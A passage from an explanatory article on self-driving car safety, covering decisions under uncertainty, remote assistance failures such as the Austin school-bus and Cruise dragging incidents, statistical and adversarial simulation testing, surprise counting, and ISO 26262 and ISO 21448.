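| 0.01% | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| 2% | 60 | 25 | 200 |
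| 10% | 60 | 106 | 1,000 |

Creeping is the best option when the chance is between about 0.06% and 5.5%. But as with a reward function, the result depends on how heavily a collision counts. If a collision counts as a million seconds, creeping at a 2% chance counts as about 205 seconds, and waiting becomes the best option. The probabilities are a bigger problem, because the software can estimate them from experience at an ordinary junction but has little experience to draw on in an unfamiliar scene. If the calculation leaves out the cyclist riding close to the parked cars, creeping into the cyclist's path will come out as the best option.

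### Nudging another driver

A car can creep forward to see what is on the road, and it can also act to find out what another driver intends. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, proposed that a self-driving car should sometimes nudge into a human driver's lane to test that person's driving style. The car can merge if the driver makes room, or go back if the driver holds speed or closes the gap. Their simulations and a user study suggested that this works significantly better than only watching the driver.

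Suppose the car initially estimates a 50% chance that the other driver is cooperative. Cooperative drivers slow down for a nudge 80% of the time, and uncooperative drivers 20% of the time. The car's estimate rises to 80% if the driver slows down and falls to 20% otherwise. Watching the same driver travel at a steady speed might reveal nothing, because both kinds of driver do that when nobody is trying to merge.

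The nudge is exploration on a public road, and a person in another vehicle bears part of the risk. It is most dangerous when the other driver is looking at a phone and won't respond at all. A nervous driver may swerve into the next lane. The car should therefore nudge only when it could avoid a collision even if the other driver did nothing, and when there is room for a sudden reaction. Even then, a driver might slow down for an unrelated reason and speed up again once the car starts to merge.

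*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) tested a related idea in simulation. An automated car and a human-driven car were in a lane that was about to end, and the human driver needed help to merge. The automated car first tested how much distance the driver liked to keep at 20 m/s. It then changed lanes and slowed down to open a gap of about that size. An automated car that only observed the driver had to open a wider gap, which disturbed the traffic behind it more. Because the drivers were simulated, the result can't show how real drivers would respond to the test.

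### Asking a larger model

Some scenes are hard to interpret even when the car can detect every object in them. Suppose another car is burning at the side of the road and the lane beside it is empty. Software that checks only for free space may drive past. To interpret such scenes, Waymo uses a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, which can draw on general knowledge such as the dangers of fire. Waymo trained the model using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and then adapted it with driving data. In the burning-car example, the model can send a signal that prompts the driving software to turn round or take another route.

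When a police officer directs traffic by hand, the car has to work out who each signal is for. The officer may raise a palm to stop one lane while the next lane keeps moving. Waymo says its vision-language model gives the driving software "hints" about situations like this, which may be far outside the ordinary training data.

The model can't control the car on its own because, according to Waymo, it is too slow and has too little spatial awareness. Such models are very large and usually produce an answer piece by piece, with a full calculation for each piece. If an answer takes two seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. Waymo therefore uses a faster network for immediate reactions. This network combines camera, lidar and radar readings. Both it and the model send their output to the part of the system that generates the car's path.

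This arrangement works much better for a fire visible from 200 metres away than for a child running into the road. It also requires the faster network to do something reasonable before the hint arrives. Waymo has given examples of what the hints can do, but no figures on how often they are right or on what happens when the two networks conflict.

### Asking a person

A car that can't make sense of a scene can also contact remote assistance staff, who answer its queries or suggest a path but don't drive it directly. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Waymo calls these workers fleet response agents. They may recognise an unusual scene quickly, but they see it only through the car's sensors, possibly after a delay.

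The clearest failure so far happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, and was one of a series of incidents there involving Waymos and school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals, and because the road had no central divider, traffic in both directions had to wait.

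An empty Waymo approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars on the bus's side of the road then passed it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed, and nobody was hurt.

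In this case the car had already done the right thing, and asking for help made the outcome worse. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't explain why the agent answered "No" or how the software weighed the answer. A better system might not let one answer settle the matter. Suppose the car's own sensors put the chance of active signals at 90%, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

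$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 32\%.$$

Waiting another minute is a minor problem compared with a one-in-three chance of illegally passing a bus while children are boarding. The car could have waited or sent the question to a second agent. This would not help if the sensors had missed the signals too, but then the software would have had less reason to send the question.

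The other traffic would have been a bad guide in Austin, where four human drivers in a row passed the bus before the Waymo did. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, suggested that a car should copy nearby human drivers when they all behave in the same way, which is sensible in many scenes. If everyone pulls over for an ambulance, for example, the car should probably pull over even if it hasn't recognised the siren.

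### Reaching a minimal risk condition

If the car can't continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it is usually stopped. A car with a small fault may be able to drive to the kerb, while one that has lost its main computer may have to stop in its lane. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ranked faults in five levels. The first two allowed the car to finish its work or its current trip. At the third it pulled over, at the fourth it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions, and at the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane.

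Cruise's cars also chose between pulling over and staying put after a collision. One of them made the wrong choice in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, wrote the most detailed account, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and could not guarantee that it was complete.

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman crossing a street against the signal paused in front of a Nissan. Its human driver hit her without braking and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane.

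| Time from the Cruise collision | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at about 35 km/h |
| −0.8 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | It hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.8 s | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then starts to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
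| 8.8 s | It comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the first impact, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have either. The larger failure came afterwards, when the software got the location of the impact wrong. It used the woman's last tracked position to work out where the car had hit her, but she was lying so low that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision, and the car tried to reach the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop it would have made for a frontal collision with a person.

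The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the spot and drove forward at up to 12 km/h. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not track them. According to Luu's notes on a separate report by Cruise's lawyers, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet (about 30 metres). It stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning against her leg, and the software interpreted the difference in wheel speeds as a faulty sensor.

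Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. The Cruise car had no general rule to check before driving on after a collision. It chose between set responses using a few details about the collision, one of which was wrong. Remote assistance could hardly have intervened, because the car was moving again less than two seconds after the impact. One remote worker later recalled that the car was already pulling over.

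Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). It estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would expect one every five to 50 weeks. Cruise said the car would have stayed still that evening with the updated software.

A simple improvement is to let a person decide when the car should move after a crash. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately after hitting a child in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and the incident has been under federal investigation since January 2026. The NTSB reports that a remote worker called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. Staying put would be less safe on a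 motorway, and this approach depends on a remote worker being available.

### When hundreds of cars stop

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution from the early days of the service. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

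The city's account is much more serious. SFCTA, the county transport authority, says more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

Remote assistance is vulnerable to this kind of event because one cause can confuse every car at once. Suppose 40 workers each need 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 80 a minute. If 1,000 cars ask within five minutes, 600 are still waiting at the end, and the last of them will wait another seven and a half minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also affected mobile networks. A car without a connection can't get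 an answer, however many workers are on duty.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, wrote for Stanford CIS that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, and that clearing them might require moving particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately may struggle to move them in the right order. Stopping may be the safest choice for one car that meets something unfamiliar, but hundreds of stopped cars can block streets that ambulances need.

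Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed that companies' use of remote assistance needs to be regulated, Insurance Journal reports. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about remote assistance, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine.

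Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests to remote staff, but it also removes a check, so the software has to be good enough to handle junctions where other drivers may be confused or impatient. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also begun to prioritise urgent problems and had improved training for its emergency hotline. It declined to say how many remote workers it has for each car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

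## How are rare dangers tested before the car meets them?

The San Francisco power cut exposed a weakness that Waymo had not discovered in testing. Driving more test miles is a slow way to find such weaknesses, because the worst situations are rare. Developers therefore create dangerous situations, mostly in simulation, and use statistics to estimate how often the resulting crashes would happen in ordinary traffic. Some of these methods reduce the amount of testing by a factor of a thousand or more, but they can only test situations that their traffic models can produce.

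### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose a car has a probability $r$ of a fatal crash in each mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a fatal crash is $(1-r)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $r$, a developer needs so many crash-free miles that a car with rate $r$ would have had only a 5% chance of completing them:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

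The last step works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for a small $r$, $\ln(1-r)$ is about $-r$.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 0.0000000109 gives about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

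This shows only that the car is no worse than the human average. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a rate to within 20%, and how many it would take to show that a car is better than human drivers if it is in fact 20% better.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
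| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The figures in the table are minimums because they treat the human rates as exactly known. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the human death rate changes over time (it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994).

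When the report appeared, Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo has now driven 200 million driverless miles, more than every figure in the injury and crash columns, so driving alone can answer some questions that it couldn't in 2016. That is still too few miles to settle the question of deaths, because even if no crash involving those cars had killed anyone, they would only show a death rate below 1.5 per 100 million miles.

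A much larger fleet would cover the miles sooner. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one contributor questions the assumption of only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, instead of the 400 years it would take a hundred cars.

But the software would change many times in 14 years. Another post in the same discussion points out that past driving is certain to be relevant only if nothing changes. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks. Each version accumulates 24 million miles, which can show only that its death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate. Miles driven on older versions still have some value, since most of the software may be the same. How much they should count depends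 on what changed, which a mileage total doesn't show.

The same post suggests asking how much the driving adds to developers' existing confidence. Suppose earlier tests made a developer 90% sure that the death rate is 0.5 per 100 million miles, with a 10% chance that it is 5. After 50 million miles without a death, the lower rate is about 99% likely. This takes far fewer than 275 million miles, but only because the developer was already 90% sure, and that confidence has to come from evidence other than driving.

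### Situations that are rare one at a time

A fleet that has driven 200 million miles will have met a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles about 20 times. If a situation occurs once in a billion miles, the fleet would expect to meet it 0.2 times, and the chance that it has met it at all is

$$1 - e^{-0.2} \approx 18\%.$$

There may be a great many such situations, so together they matter even though each one alone hardly does. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles. Together they occur once in a million miles, so a fleet driving 4 million miles a week meets four of them a week on average. After 200 million miles, it has met about 181 of the 1,000 kinds and has yet to meet the other 819.

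If there were instead 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the fleet would still meet four a week. But after 1.2 billion miles it would have seen only about 1.2% of them, compared with 70% in the first case. Fixing every problem it had met would barely reduce the number of new ones. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns of this possibility, which it calls a heavy tail. Finding enough of the unknown hazards before release might cost too much, even if the car handles all the known ones well.

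It also isn't obvious how to count the kinds of edge case. Koopman asks in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. Children, raincoats and red lights are all common, but the difficulty may lie in the combination.

### The curse of rarity

Rare situations also get lost among ordinary data. An hour on an empty motorway produces thousands of sensor readings but almost no information about how the car would crash. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that this is the real problem, whether or not the distribution has a long tail in the statistical sense.

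Their argument concerns the updates that training makes to a neural network. Each update is an average over a batch of data, and it varies from batch to batch. Liu and Feng compare the variance of updates that use all the data with the variance of updates that use only the safety-critical moments. If those moments have probability $p$, then under their assumptions

$$\text{variance with all data} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p} \times \text{variance with critical data only}.$$

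When one moment in a million is critical, the updates are at least a million times as variable, so training needs at least a million times as much data to make them equally steady. The proof assumes that the ordinary moments contribute nothing on average. Liu and Feng say the assumption needn't hold exactly, but someone must identify the critical moments correctly. They add that common remedies for unbalanced data handle ratios of about a thousand to one, whereas driving data often exceed a million to one.

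The same difficulty affects measurement. To estimate a crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, a tester needs about $(1.645/0.3)^2 \approx 30$ crashes. If the car crashes once in a million tests, observing that many takes about 30 million tests. Each improvement makes the next one harder to measure, since a car that crashes half as often needs twice as many tests.

### Scenario catalogues

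Testers can skip uneventful driving and go straight to the situations they worry about. They start with a scenario, which is a short description of a traffic situation, such as "a car cuts in ahead". They then fill in each car's speed, the size of the gap and how wet the road is. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that sorts scenario parameters into six layers: the road's shape, its signs and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information.

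The number of combinations grows quickly. A single cut-in has 60,000 versions if the two cars' speeds and the gap between them can each take ten values, the sharpness of the manoeuvre five, the road's grip four and the light three. A third vehicle with three parameters of ten values each raises the total to 60 million, and a fourth raises it to 60 billion. At ten seconds each, 60 billion versions would take about 19,000 years of simulated driving. Gigaflow simulated 9,500 years in ten days, so this is just about possible in a simple simulator, but a fifth vehicle would multiply the total by another thousand. Feng and colleagues say that existing scenario methods mainly suit short stretches of driving with few other road users.

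A pass rate also says little about risk until the tester accounts for how often each scenario occurs. If scenario $s$ occurs $f_s$ times per mile and the car crashes in a share $c_s$ of its tests, then

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \sum_s f_s\,c_s.$$

Suppose a car passes 990 of 1,000 scenarios, a 99% pass rate, and always crashes in the other ten. Its crash rate on the road depends on how often those ten occur, which the pass rate doesn't measure. If each occurs once in 100 million miles, together they add one crash in 10 million miles. If one of them occurs once in 10,000 miles, the car will crash about every 10,000 miles.

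No catalogue of scenarios can cover everything a car might meet, and one with 10,000 street scenes may still not contain a fire hose. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reviews scenario methods against a safety standard that requires the scenarios to cover the whole operational design domain and foreseeable misuse. It concludes that for fully automated driving, this implicitly means covering the real world.

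### Putting the software into a recorded crash

Real crashes are a good source of test scenarios because these situations are known to occur. The tester reconstructs a crash from the available records and replaces one of the drivers with the automated driving system.

Suppose a woman driving at 50 km/h comes round a bend and sees a stalled lorry 35 metres ahead. She starts braking two seconds later, when the lorry is only about 7 metres away, and hits it at about 32 km/h. In a reconstruction of the crash with the software driving, braking starts after half a second. The car travels about 7 metres before it brakes and 12 more while braking, so it stops 16 metres short of the lorry.

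The result depends on where the tester starts the replay. If the software takes control two seconds before the bend, it starts at the driver's speed. If it takes control a minute earlier, it may approach more slowly, or reach the bend after somebody has moved the lorry. The replay also has to be closed-loop, so that the other road users can react to what the software does.

These tests also favour the software because they use crashes that people had, often because they were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A computer avoids many of these crashes simply by monitoring the road constantly. The tests also miss the failures characteristic of software. An archive of human crashes would be unlikely to include one like Cruise's in San Francisco, where the software pulled the car over with a woman trapped underneath.

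Generated worlds make this kind of replay more flexible. Waymo says its World Model can rerun a recorded drive with the car taking a different route, for example to check whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo would have received. Waymo's published examples of this are scenic drives in places such as Norway and Death Valley, but the same method could in principle turn dashcam footage of a crash into a test.

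### Making danger common, then correcting for it

Catalogues and replays can reveal failures, but a tester who fills a simulator with dangerous events no longer knows how often the car would crash in normal traffic. Importance sampling solves this problem by giving each simulated crash a smaller weight, to compensate for making dangerous events much more common than they really are.

Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a sequence of events $x$ in ordinary traffic, and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered tests. Then

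$$P(\text{crash}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $n$ is the number of tests and $I_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. If the tester makes an event 1,000 times as common, each crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose that one in 10,000 drivers who cut in front of the test car then brakes hard, and that the test car crashes in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. The crash rate is then two per million cut-ins, so a tester who simulated ordinary traffic would need about 15 million cut-ins to see 30 crashes.

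Now the tester makes half of the drivers brake hard. The weight for these cases is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 tests, about 5,000 drivers brake hard and the car crashes 100 times. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, or two per million, which is correct. Seeing 30 crashes would take 3,000 tests, 1/5,000 as many as before.

The method gives poor estimates if the tester misjudges where the danger is. Suppose the car also crashes once in a million cut-ins when the other driver doesn't brake hard, which raises the true rate to about three per million. A run of 10,000 altered tests has only a 0.5% chance of including such a crash, so the estimate usually stays at about two. If one does occur, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to around 200 per million. Over many runs, the estimates average out to the true rate, even though almost every one of them is wrong. If the altered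 tests can't produce that kind of crash at all, the estimate will be too low however many tests the tester runs.

Long scenes make this worse, because the weight of a whole sequence is the product of the weights at each step. At ten steps a second, a ten-second scene has 100 steps. If each step is 10% more likely in real traffic than in the tests, the final weight is about 14,000. If each is 10% less likely, it is about 0.00003. A few very large weights can then dominate the result. Liu and Feng say this has made importance sampling severely inefficient for complicated scenes.

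### An adversary that looks for crashes

A tester can use reinforcement learning to find dangerous events instead of choosing them. The software being trained controls the surrounding traffic, not the tested car, and receives a reward when that car crashes.

A learner with no other goal will find crashes that nobody could avoid, such as a lorry swerving head-on into the car from two metres away. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers had applied to self-driving cars by 2018, looks for the most likely crash instead. If $u_t$ is what the other road users do in situation $s_t$, the search tries to maximise

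$$\sum_t \log P(u_t \mid s_t)$$

over all the sequences that end in a crash. Suppose one crash requires a pedestrian to make a single sudden movement with a probability of one in 1,000. Another requires five such movements in a row. The first has a log-probability of −3 (in base 10) and the second of −15, so the search prefers the first, which is also the more useful one to fix.

Feng and colleagues show how difficult the search can be. In one experiment, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car on a three-lane motorway. Every tenth of a second, it set each vehicle to one of 31 rates of acceleration or braking, or to change lanes to the left or right. The network received 20 points if the tested car crashed and nothing otherwise. A standard reinforcement-learning method made no progress because nearly all the driving it learned from was uneventful.

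The team then discarded every moment when a crash was not realistically possible within about a second, and joined the remaining moments together as if they followed one another. This removed 99.3% of the time steps, including every step of 80.5% of the simulated drives. The same learning method now found crashes. In one, three vehicles boxed the car in from different sides. In another, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second vehicle used the resulting space to change lanes into the car.

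Finding a crash doesn't show how often it would happen. Three drivers might never box in a car that way by accident, and training the car to prevent it could make it more timid in ordinary traffic. A search that finds no crashes doesn't prove the car is safe either, because the adversary may be weak.

### A thousand times fewer tests

The 2023 paper's main contribution was to combine this search with importance sampling, so that the adversary produces crashes quickly and the tester can still calculate their true frequency. The learning method is called dense reinforcement learning.

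In the altered traffic, nearly every vehicle drives as people do in recorded data. At selected moments, one vehicle may make a dangerous manoeuvre, with a probability that the network has learned. Because the tests differ from ordinary traffic only at those moments, most of the factors in the weight stay close to 1, and their product doesn't become extreme. During training, the network loses points for crashes with large weights, which happen much too rarely in the tests, given how likely they are on the road. This trains the network to produce each likely kind of crash often enough to measure.

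The team first tested a simulated car on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane motorway. The car crashed in about one test in 6 million in ordinary simulated traffic, and in about one in 300 with the adversary. After weighting, the two methods gave the same crash rate, within the experiment's precision, and similar crash types and severity. The table shows how many tests each method needed to measure the crash rate to within 30%.

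| Setting | Ordinary traffic | With the adversary | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Motorway, 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

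In the last two settings, a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove on an otherwise empty track while its software received data about simulated vehicles as if they were there. The car could therefore have dozens of collisions with them without damaging anything.

Needing fewer tests matters most for new software. A developer can't drive 275 million miles for every release, but could easily run 91,000 short simulations. The researchers also tested a second simulated car with the same adversary, without retraining it, and still needed about a thousand times fewer tests than usual. This suggests that one adversary could test several releases, though a release that failed in a very different way might need a new one.

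When the researchers trained the network on data from its own current behaviour, a common approach, the resulting fast test underestimated the crash rate. They could see the error because they had also run 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. For a car 1,000 times safer, the same check would take more than 200 billion tests, so a developer might have no practical way to notice that a fast test was wrong.

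Since then, researchers have worked on making the adversary more useful. A learner that has found one reliable crash may keep repeating it, and many versions of the same cut-in don't help a developer much. *DiCriTest* (2025) therefore looks for scenarios that are diverse as well as critical. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) lets testers adjust how aggressively the other traffic drives. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) addresses the shortage of crashes to learn from by guiding a learning policy with a continuous measure of risk.

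### What the model leaves out

All these methods are seriously limited by how well their simulations match real streets. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates match ordinary simulated traffic on average. But their simulation represents only two of the six layers, the road's shape and moving objects. It has no snow, roadworks or fire hoses, so the adversary can't use them and the crash rate doesn't include crashes involving them. The researchers say they could add more layers by collecting more data.

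A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let $m$ be the share of trips that contain something missing from the model, $c$ the chance of a crash on those trips, and $p_{\text{model}}$ the crash rate that the tests measure. The true rate is

$$p = (1-m)\,p_{\text{model}} + m\,c.$$

Suppose the car crashes once in 10 million test trips. If one real trip in a million contains something the model lacks ($m$), and the car crashes on 20% of those trips ($c$), that adds one crash in every 5 million trips. The true crash rate is three times the measured one. Running more simulations makes $p_{\text{model}}$ more precise but has no effect on $m$ or $c$.

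Generated worlds reduce $m$, since they can contain things the fleet has never recorded. Waymo's examples include a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a lorry blocking the road while facing the wrong way, and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. But someone still has to think of such scenes to request them. There is also no good way to assign them probabilities, so developers can use a failure in one to find what to fix, but can't include it in a crash rate.

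### Watching the fleet and counting surprises

The usual reply is that the fleet will find what the model lacks. Waymo's Critic already searches the fleet's logs for such problems. Some monitoring can also be done while a human drives. Liu and Feng describe Tesla's idea of a "shadow mode", which compares a human driver's actions with what the software would have done and saves the cases where the two differ, but they note that Tesla has given no details.

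Developers can also search a fleet's recordings for surprising behaviour by other road users. Research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute used a generative model to predict what road users would do, then measured how far their actual behaviour departed from the prediction in events recorded by Waymo's cars. A simple measure of surprise is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to what happened. If the model assigned a 0.1% chance to a driver turning across three lanes, the turn scores 6.9, while an event with a 99% chance scores 0.01.

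The rate of surprises can then give some idea of how many are left. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) borrows this approach from software engineering, where teams have long used the rate at which they find new bugs to judge whether a program is reliable enough. If surprises have become rare, they will probably stay rare for a while, as long as somebody is really looking for them.

Good–Turing estimation makes this more exact. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on the problem while trying to break the German Enigma code in the Second World War, as the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) recounts. For a fleet, the rule is

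$$\text{new kinds of situation per mile} \approx \frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{miles driven}}.$$

The method works because situations that have appeared once are, on the whole, about as rare as those that have only just failed to appear. In the earlier example with 1,000 kinds, a fleet would have seen about 164 of them exactly once after 200 million miles. Dividing 164 by 200 gives an estimate of 0.82 new kinds per million miles. The true figure is also 0.82, since 819 kinds remain unseen and each occurs once in a billion miles. The developer can make this estimate without knowing what any of the 819 are. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that a system has met too few times to handle reliably, though it studies machine learning on small sensing devices, not cars.

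This answers part of the objection, because it estimates something like $m$ from driving on real roads. It doesn't provide $c$, the chance that a new situation leads to a crash, which matters a great deal. At 0.82 new kinds of situation per million miles, if one first encounter in a hundred killed somebody, surprises alone would cause 0.82 deaths per 100 million miles, three quarters of the human death rate in the RAND calculation. If one in 10,000 did, surprises would hardly affect the total. A developer can't easily tell these cases apart, because 200 million miles contain only about 180 first encounters.

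The count also depends on noticing the surprises, and Waymo's Critic may miss some of them if it shares the driving software's blind spots. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* (2026) argues that many unforeseen situations don't look unusual in the data, because the system's behavior changes while its readings stay within their usual range. For example, a car's brakes might slowly weaken while every speed and brake command stays normal. Detectors that look for unusual readings are poorly suited to such cases.

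The estimate also applies only to conditions the fleet has driven in. A company that has counted surprises in Phoenix for years has learned little about how often they occur in Boston in January. When it starts service there, new situations will probably become much more frequent, and its cars will first meet each one with passengers on board.

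## What do technical standards ask developers to show?

Technical standards describe how a developer should look for hazards and argue that its car is safe, but they mostly leave the developer to decide how safe the car has to be. They also do little to limit danger during training, and the main international document on automated driving explicitly excludes that subject.

Most of these standards come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. They are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them, but UN rules on automated driving require a safety case, which is one of the standards' central ideas.

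### When nothing has broken

ISO 26262, the older standard, covers faults in a vehicle's electronics. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) summarises the standard's definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk due to malfunctioning electrical and electronic components. The standard applies if a camera cable works loose or a memory error corrupts a steering command. But even when the camera, computer and software all work as designed, the network could mistake a row of traffic cones for litter and the car could drive through it. An analysis of faults would miss this danger because nothing has malfunctioned.

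Under ISO 26262, the developer rates each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault could cause harm. A high controllability rating means a driver would struggle to prevent the harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's table, which amounts to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 puts the hazard at level D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management. Some self-steering failures reach level D, and the loss of both rear lights is level A.

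Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, applied the table to a hands-off driving feature designed only for motorways. If the car misjudges its position, it may offer the feature on a similar road beside the motorway. They rated this hazard 2 each for severity, exposure and controllability. The total is 6, so the standard requires only ordinary quality management, even though a driver who accepts the offer could have a collision that causes severe injuries.

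In a driverless car, nobody could take over, so the controllability rating would rise to 3 and the hazard would reach level A. But a higher level mainly requires more careful engineering against faults, and meeting it doesn't show that the network can tell the two roads apart.

### A lane closure under ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cars that work as designed and still misjudge a scene. It defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or parts of the system that perform too poorly. The standard excludes cyberattacks and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. It includes foreseeable misuse and remote assistance that can affect the car's decisions, so a wrong answer from remote assistance, like the one in Austin, falls within its scope.

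The 2019 predecessor covered only driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2, according to *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019). The 2022 edition covers Levels 1 to 5.

The standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely. Suppose cones close the right-hand lane of a city street while workers repair a pipe. The car should move into the left lane, and the main hazard is that it enters the closed lane and hits a worker.

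| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tests show that the car handles upright cones in daylight | Tests show that it misses cones lying flat on a wet road at night |
| Unknown | The car would handle green cones, but nobody has tried them | Wind has moved the cones so that they lead into the closed lane, and nobody has thought of this |

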